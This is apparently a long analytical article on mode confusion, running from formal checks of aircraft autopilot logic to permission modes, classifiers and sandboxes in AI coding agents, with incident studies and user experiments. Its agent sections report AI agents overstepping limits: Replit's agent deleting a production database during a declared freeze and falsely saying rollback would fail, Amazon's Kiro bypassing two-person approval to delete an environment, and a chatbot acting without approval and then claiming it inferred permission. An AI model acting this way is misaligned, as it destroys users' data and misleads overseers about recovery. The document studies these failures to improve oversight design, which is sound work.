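Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables. `pitch_mode` is one of `vert_speed`, `ias`, `alt_cap` and `alt_hold`, and `capture_armed` is true or false. A third variable, `ideal_capture`, stands for the pilot's belief that the autopilot will stop the climb at the chosen altitude. He assumed a pilot who thinks that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft gets there, unless the pilot cancels it. The variables change according to these rules:

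- Selecting vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold changes `pitch_mode` to that mode and nothing else.
- Pressing the capture button switches both `capture_armed` and `ideal_capture` to their opposite values.
- If the aircraft comes near the chosen altitude while `capture_armed` is true, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false. The pilot's belief doesn't change.
- When the aircraft arrives at the altitude, `ideal_capture` becomes false. If the capture was armed or the pitch mode was `alt_cap`, the autopilot also goes to `alt_hold` with the capture disarmed.

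The invariant is:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

The right-hand side is true when the autopilot is going to level off, either because the capture is armed or because the level-off has started. The pilot should expect a level-off in exactly those cases. A pilot who has never heard of ALT CAP can still satisfy the invariant, as long as that mode's existence doesn't change what the aircraft does.

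The search program Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium II to find a case where it does make a difference.

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | false | false | True |
| Pilot presses the capture button | `vert_speed` | true | true | True |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | `alt_cap` | false | true | True |
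| Pilot selects vertical speed | `vert_speed` | false | true | **False** |

This is the captain's sequence without irrelevant details such as the IAS button. The invariant holds through the automatic change to ALT CAP because the aircraft is still going to level off. It fails when the pilot selects a pitch mode, which would have been safe a moment earlier.

### Repairs that caused new surprises

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the same case by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed during the level-off and disarming it only when the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made this change in his model and repeated the search. The original problem was gone, but the search revealed a new one. If a pilot armed the capture and then pressed altitude hold partway through the climb, the autopilot would disarm the capture while the pilot still believed it was armed.

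Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, but they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals of the autopilot and might need a further change to stop the autopilot switching rapidly between pitch modes.

Rushby decided that altitude hold should only suspend the capture, so that the capture would become active again when the pilot resumed the climb. The next search found a case in which the pilot pressed the capture button a second time, during the level-off, to cancel the capture. The press disarmed the capture, but the autopilot was still in ALT CAP and levelled off anyway. Rushby changed the rules so that the button had no effect in ALT CAP. After that, the search found no disagreement in any of the seven states the model could reach.

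He said that the best way to resolve the last problem was not obvious, and his solution depends partly on the pilot's training. The new rule stops the button from changing either `ideal_capture` or `capture_armed`. In effect, it assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing in ALT CAP, a mode that the original mental model left out. A pilot who didn't know this and pressed the button would wrongly believe the level-off was cancelled.

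Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse `ideal_capture` at any time. He then added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. Since a mistaken belief matters most when the pilot acts on it, he required agreement only after the pilot's own actions, and the search found no surprises.

In the model, however, the pilot checks the light and acts at the same instant. In the simulator, the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the capture disarmed, which is too soon for anyone to read a display and reconsider. His sequence would even have passed the light test under the original rules, because a pilot who saw the light go out at that instant would have known nothing was armed. Anyone checking a display this way also needs to ask how quickly the state can change between looking and acting.

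### What a display has to tell the operator

Where Rushby began with a belief that a pilot might plausibly hold, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel began with what the display and manual tell the operator. In *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007), they call this description the user model and test whether it is enough for a particular task. Designers first sort the machine's internal states into classes that the operator has to tell apart. A typical task is to know which class the machine is in and which it will enter after the operator's next action.

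The user model can fail this test in three ways. In an error state, the interface indicates one mode while the machine is in another. In a restricting state, the operator can trigger a mode change that the interface and user model leave out. The Asiana crew would have been in a restricting state when they pulled back the thrust levers if nothing had indicated that this could switch off automatic speed control. In an augmenting state, the operator has been told that a change is available, but the machine cannot make it. Rushby's disabled capture button would be an example if the manual still listed a second press as a way to cancel the level-off.

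A display can be accurate at every moment and still fail. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani describe a vehicle transmission with low, medium and high speeds, which the driver selects by pushing a lever up or down. Within each speed, the transmission changes its torque level automatically, giving eight internal states in total. When the driver pushes the lever up from low, the transmission goes to medium if it is in the first or second torque level, but straight to high if it is in the third.

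If the display shows only low, medium or high, the driver can't predict where the next upward push from low will lead. Heymann and Degani suggest splitting low into two display modes, according to where that push should lead. An ordinary automatic car also changes gear by itself in Drive, but it generally doesn't announce these changes, and the driver doesn't need to know about them.

Heymann and Degani also define a blocking state, in which the machine can make a change that the interface monitors but the user model does not recognise. For each kind of state, the test looks for information that the operator needs but lacks, and the same analysis can also find information that the operator doesn't need. Two internal states can share one label if they belong to the same class, offer the operator the same commands, and still match in both ways after any identical sequence of events.

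Degani and Heymann turned this rule into a procedure for designing interfaces. In their example, it reduced a machine with 18 states and 42 transitions to a user model with 6 modes and 12 transitions. Two sets of merged states were suitable, but the procedure could not show which would make more sense to a person. It also did not establish whether to display changes that have no effect on the task, although pilots sometimes want to see them.

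### Searching a whole specification

The MD-88 model covers one belief about one function. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, searched the larger specification of a flight guidance system for design patterns that often cause confusion. A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's measured state with the desired state and generates commands to move the aircraft toward the desired state. Its mode logic determines which of its many modes are active or armed.

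They often began with a claim they expected to be false. To find every way into a mode, for example, they listed the ways they knew and claimed there were no others. Each counterexample showed them another way, which they added to the list. Roll mode, the default for sideways control, becomes active when another mode ends, and the pilot never selects it directly. They started with 19 known ways into it and ended with 21. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had been unable to list them all without the tools.

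Joshi and colleagues also looked for hidden modes, which change how the system responds but don't appear on the display. They found that the switch for the flight director, which shows pilots the guidance commands, could affect the mode labels differently depending on whether the copilot's flight director was on. The pilot could tell whether it was on only by looking at the copilot's display. They thought this probably wasn't a significant source of confusion, but the same search would find more serious cases.

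Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, applied model checking to the 2018 ISO standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. They turned four of Leveson's six design features into conditions that a good specification should meet, and had a program list every violation. The method needs only the written specification, so engineers can use it on a new system before they design an interface.

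| Condition | What it requires | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same mode, internal state, surroundings and driver input always lead to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The same is true when the driver can see only the car's speed, not its other internal variables | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | The same mode and driver input always lead to the same next mode, whatever else is happening | 8 | 8 |
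| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes without driver input | 24 | 18 |

A single run cannot show that a system is inconsistent, so for the first three conditions the program compared two copies of the specification and searched for cases where they started alike but ended in different modes.

Byrnes and Sturton traced the 116 violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. For example, the standard does not specify whether the system should follow the car in front or go to standby if that car slows down just as the driver presses cancel. They proposed giving errors the highest priority, then the driver's commands, then everything else. They left some other ambiguities, such as the automatic switch between keeping a speed and following a car, to the interface.

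To find out which violations could be dangerous, the researchers modelled eight traffic situations with one car in front and one behind. The driver always acted correctly for the mode they believed was active, then noticed and corrected the mistake after 1.5 seconds. A violation counted as dangerous if it could cause a crash from a starting position that would have been safe for a driver who wasn't confused about the mode. By this test, 62 of the violations were dangerous.

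That number depends on the assumptions. The cars began 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, a car covers that gap in 0.15 seconds, so a more typical following distance might make some of the cases harmless. Other cases could become dangerous if the driver took longer than 1.5 seconds to notice the mistake. A driver would not meet all 116 violations in one car, because each manufacturer has to settle the ambiguities somehow. But manufacturers can settle them differently, so a driver who changes cars may get a different response to the same button. The strongest result is therefore the list of seven gaps, which a revision of the standard could close.

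### Working backwards from an accident

Model checking produces a list of disagreements, and people still have to decide which ones matter. Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts treat people, software and organisations as parts of one control system. They ask how a controller's mistaken belief could lead to a harmful action, and write requirements to prevent it. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington, Leveson and colleagues, 2023) adapted STPA to mode confusion between human and automated controllers, using the Boeing 777's autopilot as an example.

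The Asiana 777 accident illustrates the reasoning. The loss is an aircraft hitting the ground short of the runway, and the harmful action is leaving the thrust at idle while the speed falls. A pilot might do that because they believe the automatic throttle is controlling the speed, so the analyst would examine what could create that belief or fail to correct it. Possible requirements include an unmistakable alert when automatic speed control stops and an automatic throttle that resumes control when the speed gets too low.

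STPA can also cover causes that are hard to put in a state machine. The airline in the Nagoya crash had postponed a recommended change to its flight control computers, and analysts who include organisations in their analysis can examine why. STPA relies on analysts to think of the right scenarios, whereas a model checker also checks sequences that nobody thought plausible. The methods work well together because analysts can use STPA to identify which beliefs are worth checking exhaustively.

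### What a clean result leaves open

Every check of this kind assumes a mental model, and real ones are hard to obtain. Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting them from individuals "notoriously difficult and expensive". People learn and forget, and while working they concentrate on the part of their knowledge that seems relevant. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that an imperfect model is still useful, because a problem found with it may well recur with other people. This is a good reason to take discovered problems seriously, but a search that finds none clears the design only for the mental model the engineer wrote down.

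Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the system against several beliefs its operators might hold. Rushby suggested turning the instruction manual into a state machine and comparing it with the system. He also suggested checking an A320 pilot's mental model against the A340 to find what conversion training should emphasise. Common mistakes found in experiments would also be worth checking, such as the belief that pressing the approach button again cancels the approach mode.

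The condition being checked may also miss some problems. Rushby's invariant compares the pilot's belief with the autopilot's modes, but it doesn't require the aircraft ever to reach its altitude. Bredereke and Lankenau use a stricter comparison, in which the system must do what the user expects and must not do anything unexpected. For example, after someone dials a number, a telephone must give either a ringing tone or a busy tone, so silence would count as a failure.

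The number of states a tool can search is another limit. Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states, although he noted that similar tools routinely search tens of millions. The number of states in a model grows very quickly as engineers add variables, especially numerical ones. Joshi and colleagues found mode logic ideal for model checking because it consists almost entirely of yes-or-no values and short lists of options. They also used a theorem prover, a program that helps a person derive general proofs. The number of states does not limit theorem provers, but using them takes considerably more expertise.

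An operator may still struggle with a system even if their mental model is correct and the search for surprises was complete. Rushby acknowledged that his method cannot detect problems caused by excessive demands on attention or by difficulty in recalling the right mental model. It can give a rough warning, because a system is probably too complicated to operate reliably if the simplest adequate mental model of it needs many states. Finding out whether a tired crew can use the system still requires experiments with people.

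### Checking an AI agent

In an AI agent, a learned model chooses which tool calls to request, and the harness applies the permission mode. The permission logic can be a small finite state machine, like an autopilot's mode logic, so engineers can check it the same way.

Suppose a harness has two permission modes. In "ask", the operator has to approve each deletion, and in "automatic", deletions go ahead without approval. When approving a deletion in ask mode, the operator can also tick a box labelled "don't ask again". The operator believes that selecting ask mode always brings the questions back. With `ideal_ask` standing for that belief, the invariant is:

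`ideal_ask = (permission_mode = ask and not dont_ask_again)`

Now suppose the operator ticks the box, switches to automatic mode and then returns to ask mode. If the harness never clears the tick, the next deletion will go ahead without the question the operator expects. A model checker would find this sequence at once. The designer could make the harness clear the tick whenever the operator selects ask mode, or display the tick next to the mode's name.

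The check does not require predicting what the AI model will do. Rushby let his aircraft come near its target altitude at any moment, even in physically impossible sequences. He pointed out that if this looser system never breaks a rule about what must not happen, a more realistic version won't either. An engineer can likewise assume that the AI model may request any tool call at any time. If no sequence of requests leads to an unapproved deletion in ask mode, that result still holds when the developer replaces the AI model with a new version. The result does depend on the real harness matching its description and on every action passing through the harness.

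The AI model's choice of actions cannot be checked exhaustively, because its input can be almost any text and there is no manageable list of states to search. Many models also choose their output partly at random. Testers can try many tasks, but they are sampling the behaviour, and they have to repeat the tests when the model changes. Checking the permission logic would not reveal that an agent might delete the wrong folder in automatic mode, because the logic allows that action.

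Permission checks also depend on what counts as a deletion. Bredereke and Lankenau assume general agreement on which events matter, and note that pilots and cockpit designers don't argue about whether pressing a button is relevant to flying. Agreement is harder to reach for tool calls. The coding agent that followed links out of a test folder ran a command that appeared to delete only test files, but it deleted live ones. A harness that checked only the folder named in the command would have allowed it, and a model checker using the same categories would have reported no error.

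Engineers can check an operator's instructions only if the harness represents them as part of its state. Summer Yue's order not to act without her approval was a sentence in the AI model's context, so engineers could not have checked it by searching the permission logic. If she had been able to select a suggest-only mode that blocked deletions, they could have checked in advance that compaction never changes the mode.

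## Permission modes in AI agents

Several AI agents now have a suggest-only mode like the one Summer Yue needed. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Mode | What runs without a question to the operator |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as moving and deleting, inside the working folder |
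| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second AI model approves, where that model is available |
| Auto | Everything the second model lets through |
| Don't ask | Only tools the operator approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review |

Anthropic calls the second model the classifier. It blocks actions that go beyond the operator's request, reach unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to come from hostile text the agent has read. By default it also blocks mass-deleting data on cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

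In a terminal, the operator presses Shift+Tab to step through the modes, and a status bar shows the current one. A settings file can specify the starting mode, and an administrator can remove the auto and bypass modes. Asking the agent in chat to change the mode has no effect.

Software updates have also changed the mode people start in. Older versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode, but by November 2026, Anthropic had made auto the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto. Manual mode still has the name `default` in configuration files, although most sessions no longer start in it.

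Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two separate controls. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a sandbox limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current workspace, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox. Network access is off by default.

The ChatGPT desktop app combines these controls into three choices, as OpenAI described them in September 2026. Under "Ask for approval", the agent can edit workspace files and run routine commands, but it asks before using the internet or leaving the workspace. Under "Auto-review", a second AI agent decides whether to grant requests for more access. "Full access" gives the agent the broadest permissions. Auto-review and full access appear in the permission menu only after users enable them in the settings. Enabling them doesn't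 select them or change existing chats. In the command-line version, users switch modes with `/permissions`. Administrators can limit which modes are available, and OpenAI allows its own staff to use only sandboxed modes.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, has its own modes, but its tab shows a mode selector only when the user's account has a mode besides the default. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered even less control when Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June 2026. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that they could not set any permissions for the browser, and that the agent could open Gmail there without permission, although it needed permission to do so outside the browser.

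### Where the boundary is enforced

Two products can offer the same setting but enforce it in very different ways. Michael and Roesner therefore divide a permission into three steps: the user specifies it, the system derives an internal rule from it, and something enforces that rule when the agent acts. They based their taxonomy on 21 systems that researchers and developers proposed between 2024 and 2026.

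| Step | Options, from least to most user control |
|---|---|
| Specifying | Nothing; plain language; labels for private and public data; fixed choices such as "always", "once" or "never"; structured rules; arbitrary code |
| Deriving | No user input; an AI prediction from the request or context; an AI translation of the user's instruction; a fixed translation; the user's rule exactly as written |
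| Enforcing | The agent's own compliance; a third party's mechanism; an AI reviewer; code that an AI writes for each task; code that an AI writes once from the policy; ordinary software; the user's decision each time |

By these categories, Yue specified her rule in plain language and relied on the agent's compliance. Codex's sandbox offers fixed choices that ordinary software enforces. Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on an AI reviewer, but the operator can add deny rules that block particular tools or commands. According to Anthropic, the harness checks these rules before the permission mode, so they apply even in bypass mode.

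Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 systems reduced the work of specifying permissions, 11 used formal specifications, and 12 had deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. No system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and commercial agents were generally better at this. The commercial products were closed, so Michael and Roesner had to infer how enforcement worked from the agents' behavior.

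Auto mode also takes into account limits that operators state in conversation. If an operator writes "don't push" (don't upload code to a shared repository), the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time, because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the limit, which is how Yue lost her instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

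Plan mode also has an exception for interactive terminal sessions that an operator starts with bypass available but not selected. In these sessions, Claude Code's harness tells the model to plan without editing but doesn't block edits, so any edit the model attempts will generally run without a permission prompt. Anthropic lists only one status-bar label for plan mode, so the operator can't tell from the label whether the software is blocking edits.

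The best-known case of an AI agent violating a stated limit involves Replit's coding agent. In July 2025, a company founder using the agent declared a freeze on code and actions and repeatedly told it not to make changes. It deleted his production database anyway (Wang, Zhu et al., *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026). The agent also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

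The word "freeze" suggested a mode, but nothing outside the AI model blocked the deletion. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against others. A harness could enforce a freeze by withholding write access to the production database until the operator lifts the freeze. The false statement about recovery was a separate failure, and it was dangerous because someone who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. A rollback control that works without the agent would have let the founder check the claim immediately.

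### When approving a plan changes the mode

Software can enforce a mode perfectly and still surprise its operator when the mode changes. A hypothetical agent might have three permission modes. In `plan`, the harness blocks all edits. In `ask`, the operator must approve each edit. In `automatic`, edits run without approval.

Approving a plan also switches this agent to `automatic`, so that it can start work. The operator thinks that approval means only agreeing to what the plan says, and still expects a question before each edit. With `ideal_control` standing for the belief that no edit can happen without approval, the invariant is:

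`ideal_control = (mode = plan or mode = ask)`

| Event | `mode` | `ideal_control` | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator selects ask | `ask` | true | True |
| Operator selects plan | `plan` | true | True |
| Agent presents its plan | `plan` | true | True |
| Operator approves the plan | `automatic` | true | **False** |

A designer might make approval return the agent to its previous mode. That works in this sequence, but if an operator had started in `automatic` and switched to `plan` as a precaution, approval would put the agent straight back in `automatic`. Having approval always switch the agent to `ask` avoids both problems, though operators who want automatic edits then need one more step.

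Claude Code makes the same kind of transition, but it names the next mode in the question. Anthropic lists three answers: approve and use auto mode, approve the plan but review each edit, or keep planning. An operator who reads them knows what will happen. But the first answer varies between sessions. If auto mode is unavailable, it accepts edits automatically instead, and if the operator started the session with bypass enabled, it switches to bypass. An operator who chooses it by habit may therefore get a different mode in another session.

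The keyboard shortcut is riskier. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but when the approval question is open, the same keys approve the plan, and an operator who wants to leave has to press Esc first. The agent presents its plan whenever it is ready, so the question could appear just before the operator presses the keys. A similarly timed change caught out the MD-88's captain. The warning about Esc appears in the November version of Anthropic's documentation but not in the September version.

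Even when a user succeeds in leaving plan mode, the next mode may not be a cautious one. If auto mode is available and bypass is not, auto comes next in the Shift+Tab cycle, and Claude Code switches to it without asking for confirmation. Separate keys for approving a plan and changing the mode would remove the ambiguity, and leaving plan mode could always lead to Manual.

### The six causes of mode confusion in agents

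Leveson's six design features all have counterparts in agents. Most of the evidence comes from product documentation and tests, because public incident reports rarely record which mode an agent was in.

The Shift+Tab shortcut is ambiguous because the same input has two meanings. The label "Don't ask" is also ambiguous. It makes the harness refuse any action it would otherwise have to ask about, but an operator could read it as permission to go ahead. None of the incidents that Wang and colleagues recount began with a misread label or shortcut.

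Michael and Roesner observed that the Claude chatbot applied its "Needs approval" setting inconsistently. With a permission set this way, it created an email draft without asking and marked the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. The other two settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely. An unsent draft does little harm, but an operator whom the chatbot has asked for approval several times will reasonably expect it to ask every time.

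Claude Code also makes indirect mode changes. According to Anthropic, auto mode pauses and the harness starts asking the operator for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. This is a sensible protection, like an autopilot levelling off to protect its speed. But auto mode resumes when the operator approves the action. The operator has then handed later decisions back to the classifier, but may think they have approved only one command. Wang and colleagues report no accident caused by such a change.

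Users can supervise a Claude Code session running on their own computer from a phone or web page, but missing feedback has caused a documented fault in the remote display. In earlier versions, some of these sessions did not report their permission mode, so the display could show the wrong one. Anthropic fixed this for most modes, but sessions still never report bypass mode. If someone at the computer switches to bypass, the remote display does not change, which is an error state in Degani and Heymann's sense.

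Operators also need to see what an agent is doing within a mode. In a case that the AI Incident Database lists as an allegation, a user asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop. According to Wang and colleagues, the user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. "Clean up" can mean moving files or deleting them, and a list of the files the agent was about to delete would have let the user catch the misunderstanding before any were lost.

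In Michael and Roesner's tests, Cowork users also couldn't revoke a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder from within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. Yue's failed attempts to stop OpenClaw from her phone are a more urgent example of an operator's limited authority over an agent.

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, illustrates an unintended side effect of inherited permissions. In December 2025, Amazon assigned it to fix a bug, and it inherited an engineer's elevated access. Wang and colleagues, drawing on a public incident repository, say this let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took down a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in mainland China for about 13 hours.

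Amazon disputes press reports that blamed the AI, and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The two explanations of the mechanism are compatible, because the agent chose a destructive repair and the access controls allowed it. The permissions were meant for an engineer whose judgment was part of the safeguard, but the agent received the same access without that judgment. Companies can avoid this by giving agents their own accounts, with only the access that the task requires, and by never counting an agent as one of the two approvers.

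### What public incident reports contain

The Replit, Cowork and Kiro cases come from a collection that Wang and colleagues assembled to study failures between people and AI agents. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as of 17 June 2026. They selected records that named at least one of 98 agent products, had an "agentic" tag, or had the word "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

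They then excluded cases that did not involve a real agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or arose outside the agent's interaction with people. This left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. To check how much the search had missed, they screened 280 of the unselected records and found 23 more that qualified. At that rate, the two databases would contain well over 200 further cases, but all 23 fit the existing categories.

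Two researchers developed the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents, revising them more than 16 times. They then tested the final version by independently coding 139 incidents. Their agreement on the categories ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They also coded each case as low autonomy if the user was involved in every contribution, or high autonomy if the agent led the work.

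Wang and colleagues call their 12 categories "failure modes", the usual engineering term for kinds of failure. One incident can belong to several.

| Kind of failure | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Source of information is unclear | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Agent's identity or role is unclear | 88 | 63 | 25 |
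| User has insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No time to intervene | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Agent's behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| User becomes unhealthily dependent | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Delegated authority extends too far over time | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Attempt to intervene or hand over fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |

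Wang and colleagues warn that these numbers describe publicly reported incidents and do not estimate how often each failure happens in use. Journalists are more likely to report severe cases and consumer products, and companies may never disclose failures they catch internally. The collection also covers much more than tool-using agents, including companion chatbots and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Only 242 of the incidents involved high autonomy.

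All 12 categories occurred at both levels, so keeping the user more involved does not rule out any of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent, not only on the AI model. The cases make this plausible, but the study could not test it directly because most high-autonomy incidents are recent and so involve different models and products as well as different settings. Wang and colleagues rightly propose an experiment that keeps the model and task the same and changes only the settings.

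Neither database records the agent's autonomy level, whether it needed approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. If they recorded the active permission mode and who or what last changed it, researchers could count cases of mode confusion among agents. For now, the absence of such cases from incident reports is weak evidence of how common they are.

### Fewer questions or a firmer boundary

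Anthropic's case for auto mode is largely practical. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the original default asked for approval of every file edit and command, so a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Some developers turned off all the checks instead. For them, a reviewer that blocks some dangerous actions is an improvement over having no checks. Frequent approval requests can also reduce safety, because people who see too many tend to approve them without reading.

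However, the boundary is harder to predict in auto mode than in Manual. In Manual, an operator can learn that edits trigger a permission prompt. In auto, whether an action goes ahead depends on another model's judgment and on a long list of rules that changes with the software version. Claude Code used to block all direct pushes to a repository's default branch, later allowed routine ones, and now generally allows pushes to any branch, subject to other checks. An update can therefore make an operator's mental model wrong while the status bar still reads "auto mode on". Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

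A sandbox can reduce the number of permission requests while leaving the boundary less uncertain. Codex can work freely inside a folder because the operating system limits the damage it can do elsewhere, so the operator only has to consider requests to go beyond the sandbox. If an AI reviewer handles those requests, some of the uncertainty returns, but it affects fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer's job as deciding whether a specific action should cross the boundary. The sandbox does little to protect valuable work inside the folder, so people also need backups.

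Another approach is to let people write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions. The assigned tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

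One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For another group of 44, an AI reviewer had already approved eight actions and left ten for the participants to decide. The remaining 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

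The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve every action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the gap with the approval group was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the reviewer group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

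Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Only 15 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced the average number of questions from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

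The study doesn't show that writing rules made people more permissive. Participants in the rules group saw questions only about actions they had set to "ask", and Yan could not determine why they approved more of them. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, though an analysis without them gave similar results. No participant's real money or data was at risk. Some of the unnecessary actions may have been welcome, since all 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call.

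The conditions of the comparison also favored the AI reviewer, which had referred all seven unnecessary actions to the participants. The results therefore show how people decided when the reviewer missed none of these actions. A less reliable reviewer would have allowed some of them without asking the participants.

Even a firm rule works only if software can recognise the actions it covers. Yan built a separate classifier that used an AI model to sort software tools into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulated test of "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The study with participants avoided this problem by assigning every action to a category in advance.

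Most participants gave up some protection for their private information by choosing "ask". Both actions in that category were unnecessary for the assigned tasks, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Participants didn't know which actions were coming, so keeping the decision open was understandable. Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose, and offering narrower rules based on their later decisions. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to the same person could allow those automatically and still be asked about messages to anyone new.

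## Approving, stopping and undoing automated actions

A permission mode determines when an agent must ask, but whether asking prevents harm depends on the person who answers. To stop a harmful action, an operator has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the intervention then has to take effect. All of this has to fit into the time before the harm becomes permanent:

`notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time until permanent harm`

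An approval request gives the operator as long as they need, because the agent waits for an answer. An operator who watches a running agent may not have enough time to interrupt it before it does harm. The ability to undo an action gives the operator more time by postponing the moment when harm becomes permanent.

### What control rooms and vehicles taught

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. For control-room operators, this usually meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Taking over requires more skill than routine control because something has already gone wrong, but operators get less practice as the automation improves. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely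 have to intervene in them.

She also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person or can weigh more factors, the person monitoring it can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A developer whose agent writes code faster than anyone can read it is in much the same position.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with a simulated expert system whose level of automation ranged from giving advice to making the decisions itself. When the system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide for themselves than those who had been working manually. They had noticed the basic facts of the situation about as well, but understood them less well.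 Intermediate levels of automation caused a smaller loss of understanding. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from working through a problem to watching a machine do so. The experiment was short and left little time for skills to fade, so operators can apparently fall out of the loop long before their skills decline.

In an emergency, operators may instead get far more alarms than they can respond to, which engineers call an alarm flood. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation.

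ISA-18.2, an alarm management standard for process plants, treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. These rates are targets, not legal limits. Plants can meet them partly by removing alarms that don't require a response. Operators who get used to dismissing such alarms may also dismiss an important one.

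In automated driving, the driver has a deadline for taking back control. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver attends to something else. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and continues driving. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and add a physical signal, such as vibration. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre normally can't start until at least ten seconds after the request, but it can start immediately if there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

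The regulation therefore requires a safe outcome even if the driver never responds. For an agent awaiting approval, the simplest fallback is to keep waiting. This is usually harmless, but it may not be if the agent has stopped halfway through a job, such as after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database. Designers need to place approval requests at points where the agent can stop and leave everything working.

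### How often people approve and interrupt

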